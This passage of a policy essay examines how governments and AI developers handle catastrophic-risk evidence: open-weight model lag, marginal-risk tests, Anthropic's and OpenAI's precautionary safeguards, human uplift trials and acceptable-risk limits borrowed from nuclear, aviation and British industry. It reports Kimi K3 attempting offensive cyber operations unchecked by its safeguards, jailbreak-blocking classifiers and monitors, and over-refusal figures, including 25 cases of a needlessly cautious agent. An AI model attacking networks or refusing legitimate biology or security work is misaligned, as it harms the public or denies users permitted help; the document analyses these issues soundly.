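NTIA warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind NTIA's work six months later, but some monitoring followed anyway. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the comparison was made under Trump's AI Action Plan, which calls for evaluations of foreign systems. This may explain why it covered cost and adoption as well as security. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. That gap is in effect a measurement of NTIA's runway, the time before open models catch up with the frontier.

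The test that best fits NTIA's plan came in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had put its Kimi K3 model online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Four days before that deadline, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported joint tests in which Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete, in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

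If the US government had set a threshold for this ability, officials could have compared the result with it before the planned release. The government has collected evidence, as NTIA wanted, but it does not appear to have published any indicators or thresholds of the kind NTIA proposed to show what evidence would make it act. A threshold would still have had limited force here, because US law cannot easily stop a company in China from publishing a model's weights.

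### The marginal-risk test

NTIA based its finding on marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had set out a way to assess that risk in February 2024. Several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, so they had an interest in the outcome. The test has five steps, followed by a statement of the assumptions behind the answers. The table summarises how the paper applies it to two harms.

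| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | People target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have free tools for this | Photoshop and face-swapping software; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Defenders use similar tools, pay people who report flaws, and layer their protections | Online platforms take down known images |
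| Added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Much easier for non-experts, with documented victims |
| Ease of defence | Models also help defenders | Hard, because many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and the balance between attack and defence does not change dramatically | People will go on misusing the models already released |

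They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second, so the test does not automatically favour openness. They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the test and found six incomplete, meaning that none of the six was enough on its own to show an added risk. They acknowledge that this does not mean the six studies were flawed.

The answer on software flaws is now much less convincing. The joint tests indicate that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone has given it initial access, so the assumptions in the table's last row matter far more than they did in early 2024.

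### Small steps from a moving baseline

A marginal-risk test also depends on what one compares the new model with. NTIA counted only the risk that future open models would add to the open models already released. If each release adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, ten releases multiply the original risk by

$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6,$$

although no single step looks alarming. Suppose the original risk was a 1% chance of disaster each year, and the regulator will accept no more than 2%. The eighth release takes the risk past her limit. If she compares it only with the seventh, she sees the same 10% increase that she has accepted seven times already.

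NTIA had a sensible reason for its baseline, since nobody can recall the earlier models and restricting the newest one removes only the risk it adds. That added risk is the right measure of what a restriction would achieve, but it should not be used to decide whether the total risk is acceptable. NTIA itself warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

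Allowing risk to rise can be justified. If each of ten releases adds more benefit than risk, so do all ten together. But a regulator should not allow a release just because its added risk is small, since its added benefit may be even smaller. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no mechanism for trading benefits against risks, so a regulator who relied on it alone could easily make this mistake. She would do better to track the total added risk since a fixed date as well as the latest increase. She would also have to act on the total early, because by the eighth release the first seven can no longer be recalled.

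### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open one. The baseline for control could therefore rise with each stronger open release, exempting more closed models.

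Export controls on closed model weights burden companies relatively little, because a company that sells access to a closed model seldom needs to send its weights abroad. A ban on open release would take the model away from everyone who wanted to run or study it. Under the break-even formula, the less burdensome restriction needs less evidence. This is a reason to control the weights that companies already guard and exempt the ones that anybody can copy, even though that may seem odd.

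The export rule did not last long enough for anyone to tell whether it worked. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with other countries, but did not dispute the danger of leaked weights. Export controls on models returned in June 2026, when a US order applied them to a deployed model.

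### Resilience or tiered release

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue against relying on restricted access. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, regardless of who has the models. Restricting access works only if every developer able to build a dangerous model complies, and the number of such developers grows as costs fall. Restriction also concentrates AI in a few companies, so a failure at one affects many people. They would put defences where the attacks happen. For example, an email filter can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, and defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

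The table's second case partly supports them. Kapoor and colleagues think it is generally infeasible to stop the spread of image models that run on a phone, but feasible to crack down on versions people have tailored to make sexual images.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tiered release instead. How openly a developer could share a model would depend on how safe the developer had shown it to be, and the most capable models would stay closed until there was credible evidence that their risks could be mitigated. Government AI institutes would develop the thresholds and tests. Özcan and colleagues also want spending on resilience, but they don't think it is enough by itself, because the release of open weights can't be undone.

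Tiered release puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread statement did, but its weakness is that developers may not comply. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic flagged its Claude Opus 4 model as a potentially high weapons risk, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure skill with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. The example still shows that one company's caution does not bind another, which is a large part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

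Resilience, like Wildavsky's learning from error, works better against phishing than against a pandemic. Tiered release is therefore most valuable for models that could help someone make a pathogen. This is true even if some developers don't adopt it, because each developer that does still delays the danger.

### How far behind open models are

How long that delay lasts depends on how quickly open models catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, measures this with an index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* adds an estimate for cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses AISI's own tests.

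| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber skills | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

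An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the general lag at three months, so the lag has not simply shrunk. Estimates also depend heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI, which included tests that are not public, found eight. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would bring Epoch's four months close to CAISI's eight. It also warns that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models look worse than they are.

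These figures imply a short head start for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported an AISI official's view that open models might be only five to seven months behind. An open equivalent would then arrive between September and November. Kimi K3's one success on The Last Ones came sooner, in July. But in tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running its own code on the target. The leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

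Suppose a government restricts a closed model for two years and an equally capable open model appears after six months. The restriction protects people only for those six months, but its burden lasts the full two years. Lifting it when the open model appears would give the same protection with a quarter of the burden. A short lag between closed and open models is therefore a reason to keep such restrictions short and to review them whenever a strong open model appears, but it does not make them worthless.

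The value of those months depends on what defenders do with them. If they fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they can fix 47–65% before attackers have an open model when the lag is six to ten months, but only 34–52% when it is four to seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare. Governments have less time too, and a lead time of four to eight months strengthens Winter and Bullock's case for having legal powers ready in advance. The same lead time may help less in biology than in software, because preparing a new vaccine or a stockpile of protective equipment can take longer.

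## Safeguards applied because danger could not be ruled out

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can sell access to the model while blocking its most dangerous uses. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent that July. Each company added new safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, although neither had established that it was.

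### From threshold to safeguard

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models, and nine of the policies set capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. They generally put if-then commitments into practice in four steps:

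1. The company describes a way its model could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon.
2. It sets the capability threshold at which a model would need stronger protection.
3. It tests each new model, often in a version without safety training, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.
4. If the model has reached the threshold, the company applies specified safeguards, and holds back the release until they are ready.

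Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In 2025 it required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while developing it.

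OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic used a 2023 baseline. Because these baselines are fixed, they avoid the problem with NTIA's, which rises with every release. The companies promise to bring risk down to acceptable levels or to "sufficiently minimize" it, but they don't attach a probability to either phrase.

### The rule for inconclusive tests

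Anthropic divides its tests into two kinds. A rule-out test is fairly easy to run, and a model that does badly on it is below the threshold. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and usually requires a trial with people. Many models do too well on a rule-out test to be cleared before anyone has completed a rule-in test. The policy therefore needs a default for these models.

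Suppose the danger threshold is a tripling of a novice's performance, and testers estimate that a new model multiplies performance by between 1.5 and 4. A company that adds safeguards only when danger is proven would release the model without extra ones, because the true figure may be below 3, while a company that adds them unless danger is ruled out would do so here, because the figure may be above 3. If better tests narrowed the range to between 1.5 and 2.5, neither company would need the extra safeguards.

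Anthropic's policy used the more cautious default. It required the higher standard both for models that had reached the threshold and for models that Anthropic had "not yet determined" were "sufficiently far below" it. This put the burden of proof on the developer, as the EU's compute presumption does. It was also a margin-of-safety rule in Stewart's terms, because being just below the threshold was not enough to exempt a model.

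If safeguards require proof of danger, a company gains from weak tests, because inconclusive results leave it free to release the model. Requiring safeguards whenever danger remains possible gives the company a reason to test more thoroughly, since inconclusive results then lead to extra expense and annoyed customers. This incentive is weaker when the company also decides how much doubt is too much. No test can rule out danger completely, and Anthropic did not say how confident it had to be.

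Inconclusive results are likely to be common. Epoch AI found that models had quickly come close to perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, so these tests can no longer rule out danger. Trials with people are rare and slow. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one at Anthropic and none at six other developers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such studies can take months to plan and run.

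### Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

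Anthropic's analysis had treated an uplift of up to 2.8 as acceptable and one of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, and every participant made errors that Anthropic classed as critical failures. Anthropic still applied the ASL-3 safeguards because the result was too close to the limit of that range.

This was reasonable because the trial was imprecise. Anthropic gave both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If the true averages were 38% for the control group and 50% for the Opus 4 group, the uplift would be only 1.3, but if they were 12% and 76%, it would be 6.3. The upper threshold, an uplift of 5, also made little sense for this trial. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4, so the trial could hardly have reached the threshold however dangerous the model was.

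The other evidence was mixed. On two automated virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the capability out and one above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. But it beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, fewer than the 27 that would have worried Anthropic. Some outside testers said that Opus 4's performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested before.

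Sonnet 4 also scored above the rule-out line on the virology tasks, at 55% and 64%, but Anthropic concluded that it did not need ASL-3. It based this on the whole body of results, including the smaller uplift and Deloitte's view that Sonnet 4 was clearly less capable than Opus 4. That is a sensible way to read uncertain tests, but it means the decision depended on judgement as much as on any threshold.

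Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two further reasons for acting early. The company wanted the safeguards ready before a model definitely needed them, and it expected to need practice in running them. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of content, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's safeguards that work across many requests. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft.

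The ASL-3 safeguards blocked some legitimate requests. Anthropic called these false positives "inevitable", expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, and offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. In one test, Opus 4 refused only 0.07% of harmless requests on sensitive topics. But Anthropic published separate results for the model with ASL-3 safeguards only for harmful requests, so the 0.07% figure does not show how often the classifiers would block a biologist's legitimate work.

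### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates the agent High in biology and chemistry, but says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several recent improvements, though each looked minor, could together push a model over it. The earlier example of ten releases that each add 10% to the risk has the same pattern.

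Outside tests gave this some support. The biosecurity group SecureBio chose ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, and the agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. The agent did no better than earlier models on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience. They also thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the agent's mistakes could set back even someone with some experience by months. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

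The drawbacks for users were clearer than with Opus 4. OpenAI trained the agent never to give detailed practical help on dual-use biology, which includes work on vaccines and medicines. It also added a monitor that controlled which answers about biology users could see. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 84% of the content it was meant to catch, but 35% of the items it flagged were safe. OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous answers. Sixteen specialists who tried to defeat the safeguards also reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed needlessly cautious.

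OpenAI planned to give vetted institutions a less restricted version, which would help an established laboratory more than a student working alone. It also rated its next main model, GPT-5, as High, again without definitive evidence.

*Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the precautionary rating as a model for other developers. A critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, objected that OpenAI's standard for protecting the model from theft was too vague for outsiders to show whether the company had met it. Both can be right, since a company can choose a cautious rating and still leave outsiders unable to check the safeguards that followed.

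### The same reasoning for cyberattacks

In February 2026 OpenAI applied the rule to cybersecurity. A model is High in this field if it removes obstacles to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests of whether a model can find flaws, carry out a complete attack and work consistently. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient.

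GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first to pass all three tests. OpenAI had kept its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. The new model scored 90% on the consistency test, and the old one scored 87%. The test had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the difference was about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. Any fixed threshold will sometimes separate two models that are nearly the same, but this matters less if crossing it triggers safeguards rather than a ban.

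Paying customers could use GPT-5.3-Codex for ordinary programming. Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* reports that OpenAI did not offer unrestricted access for high-risk security work and at first withheld full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* adds that OpenAI sent high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, and that security professionals might have to join a trusted-access programme to keep using GPT-5.3-Codex for such work. A tester hired to attack a company's network to find its weaknesses could therefore get worse help until OpenAI approved her.

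Six months later OpenAI applied the same reasoning one level higher. Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Because a Critical rating requires safeguards during development, OpenAI first restricted its own staff's access, pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and it limited the full abilities to a small group of testers. Astra's level had been in doubt for 25 days. If OpenAI had waited for a firm finding before tightening controls, its staff would have worked on a Critical model under weaker controls in the meantime.

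### Trials with people

Controlled trials have not settled whether AI models help people plan biological attacks. In a 2024 study, RAND, an American research institute, had small teams write attack plans and found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model. In a trial that OpenAI published the same year, 100 biologists and students answered written questions. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

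*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of whether AI models help novices with biology tasks. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers and included Claude Opus 4, so the trial bears directly on whether that model needed ASL-3.

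| Study | Participants | What they did | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Small teams | Wrote plans | – | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 biologists and students | Answered written questions | – | Slightly better, not significant |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Wrote a plan in up to two days | 25% | 63% (Opus 4) |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | 33–48 for each result | Took two one-hour written quizzes | 44.7% and 37.8% | 50.5% and 36.9% |
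| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Worked in a laboratory for eight weeks | 6.6% finished the core tasks | 5.2% finished them |

In the laboratory, four people with models and five without completed the three core tasks. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less reliable than the comparison they had planned.

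Models seem to help more with writing a plan than with carrying one out, though the comparison is loose because Anthropic measured points on a marking scheme and Hong and colleagues measured completed tasks. Both groups of participants in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching someone do a procedure teaches things that text does not.

### Why a null result is not an all-clear

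A difference between groups is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. When few people succeed, even a model that helps a great deal may not produce a significant difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. So few did that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success.

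Consider someone who, before the trial, thought it equally likely that models double the odds and that they make no difference. If they double the odds, the trial had a 64% chance of missing it. If they make no difference, it had about a 95% chance of finding nothing significant. After the trial, the probability that models double the odds is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.64}{0.5\times0.64+0.5\times0.95}\approx 0.40.$$

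The trial should lower her estimate from 50% to 40%, which is a long way from ruling the effect out.

The pooled interval is more informative because it makes an average benefit of more than about 2.6 times unlikely, which counts against the more dramatic warnings about models of that period. Its upper end is slightly below the 2.8 times that Anthropic treated as acceptable, though Anthropic chose that figure for a written test. This is probably the best evidence that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3, and it came nine months after the decision.

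But a small average benefit can matter when the harm is large. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to make a weapon and each has a 0.1% chance of success. Multiplying that chance by 1.4 raises the expected number of successes from 1 to 1.4 a year. The danger also comes mainly from unusually able and persistent people, while the trial measured ordinary novices, 40% of whom never showed the models an image. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

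OpenAI's quizzes from July 2025 used a better method for ruling out an effect. OpenAI tested whether the agent had a large effect, of at least 0.6 standard deviations, rather than any effect at all, and the results were clearly below that threshold. The agent could still have had a smaller effect. The participants also used it with its safeguards on, so the quizzes tested residual risk and cannot show whether the safeguards were necessary.

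Trials also go out of date, and null results do so faster than positive ones. If a model helps novices, a more capable successor probably will too, but the next model may help them even if a trial of the current one found no effect. Hong and colleagues' participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available to them only on day 28. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, newer tools built for biology were making fewer errors, and people had had more practice with models.

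This delay makes precautionary safeguards hard to remove. Anthropic said it might lift ASL-3 from Opus 4 if further tests put the model below the threshold. But a good trial takes so long that the company will usually be selling a more capable model before the results arrive, and those results won't show that the newer model is below the threshold. OpenAI was still applying its High rating for biology to GPT-5.3-Codex seven months after the release of ChatGPT agent. A provisional safeguard can easily become permanent without anyone establishing that it is needed. Exemptions for vetted users reduce the harm an unneeded safeguard does, but they leave it in place for everyone else.

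### Thresholds their authors can amend

Safeguards of this kind let a company keep selling its model. For cases where no adequate safeguard exists, METR found that nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. All twelve provided for the company to update its policy.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

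A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company removes little of the risk if a rival is about to release an equally capable model. But if two equally advanced companies both adopt this condition, neither will pause, because neither has a significant lead, even if each would prefer that both did. A promise to pause if the other company also pauses would address the same worry and leave a joint pause possible.

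Two months after weakening its pledge, Anthropic was still cautious enough to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, although its policy would have allowed a wider release. But outsiders could not have predicted that decision from the policy, and published thresholds are meant largely to make such decisions predictable.

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object to companies setting and judging their own thresholds. They point out that food and drug manufacturers cannot be the sole judges of their products' safety. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning line for cyberattacks, and Newman and colleagues found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds that include a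 margin of safety. An independent body would also need a rule for inconclusive tests, but it would not lose sales by applying one.

A stated level at which a duty begins is still a threshold even if whoever set it can change it. Legislators amend their thresholds too, and the AI Act requires the European Commission to keep its compute threshold up to date, but the Commission does not have to comply with its own rule. A company that sets its own threshold does, and it has the strongest reason to amend it when one of its models is about to cross it and the safeguards are expensive or not ready, which is also when everyone else most needs the threshold to hold.

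The timing of a change is therefore important evidence of why it was made. An amendment made long before any model approaches the threshold may simply reflect better knowledge, while one made in the weeks before a launch deserves suspicion. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their reasons for a change, which can help outsiders tell the two apart. A company could go further and apply each amendment only to models it has not yet started training. This would make its thresholds much firmer, provided that someone outside the company could stop it from repealing that rule.

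## Setting a number for acceptable risk in nuclear power, aviation and AI

Anthropic and OpenAI promised to keep the risk from their models acceptable, but never said what probability of disaster would be unacceptable. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and chemical plants set such limits decades ago. They had more failure data than anyone has for AI, though less than the precision of their figures suggests.

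### Nuclear power: a thousandth of the risk people already run

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Travers (2001) recounts in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that recommendations from the presidential commission on the accident led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state how safe a reactor should be. The NRC published its safety goals in 1986, after workshops and public comment.

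The goals limit a reactor's risk relative to the dangers its neighbours already face. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying of cancer. Roughly 1 in 2,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the first goal allowed a plant to add a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million. Many industry commenters wanted 1% instead and thought 0.1% would be hard to achieve. They were disagreeing about how much extra danger the neighbours should have to accept, which no accident record could have settled.

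There were few accidents to count, so the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 instead divided a meltdown into smaller failures and combined their probabilities. For example, if a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and its backup generators fail on one such occasion in 1,000, it will lose all power about once in 20,000 years. US regulators now expect operators to use such methods to show that a reactor will suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years, according to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. The French limit is ten times stricter.

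The results depend heavily on the inputs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Watts Bar's calculated chance of an accident was at first about 13 times Sequoyah's, but only twice as high after some recalculation. The ratio therefore changed more than sixfold. By comparison, the whole dispute about the safety goal was over a factor of ten. The NRC didn't make the goals a regulation. Travers says they influence its decisions, mainly through the guidelines it uses when considering safety improvements at existing plants.

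### Aviation: one in a billion

Aviation regulators started from the accident record. *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, derives the limit for a catastrophic failure in four steps:

1. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. About 10% of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which makes one per 10 million hours.
3. New designs should do no worse than that.
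4. An aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each bring it down, so each one gets a hundredth of the total.

$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}.$$

According to the guidance, the figure of 100 is arbitrary. It gives each failure a fixed share of the accident target, so engineers can check one system at a time instead of having to analyse all of an aircraft's systems together. But if a complicated aircraft had 1,000 such failures, each exactly at its limit, its accident rate would be ten times the target.

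The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a different past accident rate, four system-related accidents per 10 million hours, and presents the target of one per 10 million hours as an improvement. The two accounts differ by a factor of four on the past rate but arrive at the same target, which suggests that the target was based partly on judgement and not only on data. American guidance from 1988 sets the same one-in-a-billion limit.

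Test flights cannot demonstrate a rate that low. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already explained in *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) that aircraft systems were becoming too complex for engineers to judge some failures from tests and historical data alone, and suggested analysis as well. For example, if two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if a single software fault can stop both, the failures are not independent, and the true rate could be as high as once in 100,000 hours. The FAA was still standardising the criteria for these analyses in *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

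### Three bands in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first published its limits in February 1988. Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, had recommended this, and the HSE believed the public should have an accurate account of industrial risks. The HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) set out a general framework with three bands.

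| Band | One person's yearly risk of death | What the HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Change the activity or stop it, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | In between | Make the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing further |

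In the middle band, the HSE requires operators to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people, or 0.005 expected deaths a year. A device that halves the risk for 20 years prevents 0.05 expected deaths. In 2001 the HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the device is worth £50,000. The operator should still install it if it costs £60,000, but need not if it costs £5 million.

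The HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The HSE based this limit on a decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived next to several industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements. The HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites, and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

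The limit is also less strict than the word "intolerable" implies. The HSE later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded it. According to the HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its policy was not to enforce reductions where the only concern was the number of people a single accident might kill. It asked operators to take cheap measures voluntarily and hoped for further reductions when old plants were replaced.

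### The HSE limit applied to AI

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by an event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which is close to the HSE's threshold of 50 or more deaths, but it sets no frequency. A regulator that borrowed the HSE's frequency would treat a frontier model as intolerable if it expected the model to cause an event with 50 or more deaths more than once in 5,000 years of use.

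She might hope to check this from experience. If such events happen at a rate of $\lambda$ per model-year, the chance of seeing none in $n$ model-years is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 model-years without an event, the upper bound is 1% a year, which is 50 times the limit. To bring the bound down to the limit of 1 in 5,000, she needs 15,000 model-years without an event, which would take 150 years with 100 models in use at a time.

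Even this calculation makes several generous assumptions:

- Every model-year carries the same risk. In fact new models can do things that old ones could not, so a quiet year with an old model says little about its successor.
- Events are independent of one another. A single widely shared jailbreak could lead to several attacks.
- Investigators would notice every event and trace it to the model. If they traced only half, she would need 30,000 model-years.
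- A model in use for a year is comparable to a chemical site operating for a year.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. Unlike a chemical site, which endangers its neighbours, a model can affect people anywhere. The HSE's limit applies to each site separately. If all 1,400 British sites were exactly at the limit, the country could expect such an accident every three or four years. One forecast puts 165 models above the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028, and if each were exactly at the limit, together they would cause one about every 30 years. If the regulator instead treated the whole AI industry as one installation, all its models together would have to meet the limit, and she would need 15,000 calendar years of experience to confirm that they did.

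Larger disasters make this worse. A simple way to extend the limit is to hold deaths multiplied by frequency constant, so that an event ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. An engineered pandemic that killed 5 million people would then have to be rarer than 1 in 500 million a year, and showing this by the rule of three would take 1.5 billion model-years.

Aviation and nuclear power both set failure rates that are hard to confirm by observation. Confirming a rate of one failure per billion hours would take 3 billion hours, and confirming a rate of one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years would take 30,000 reactor-years, more than the world's reactors have run so far. Engineers instead estimate the overall rate by adding up the failure rates of parts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this method is hard to apply to AI because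 it assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail. A general-purpose model works in open-ended surroundings, and much of the danger comes from how people choose to use it.

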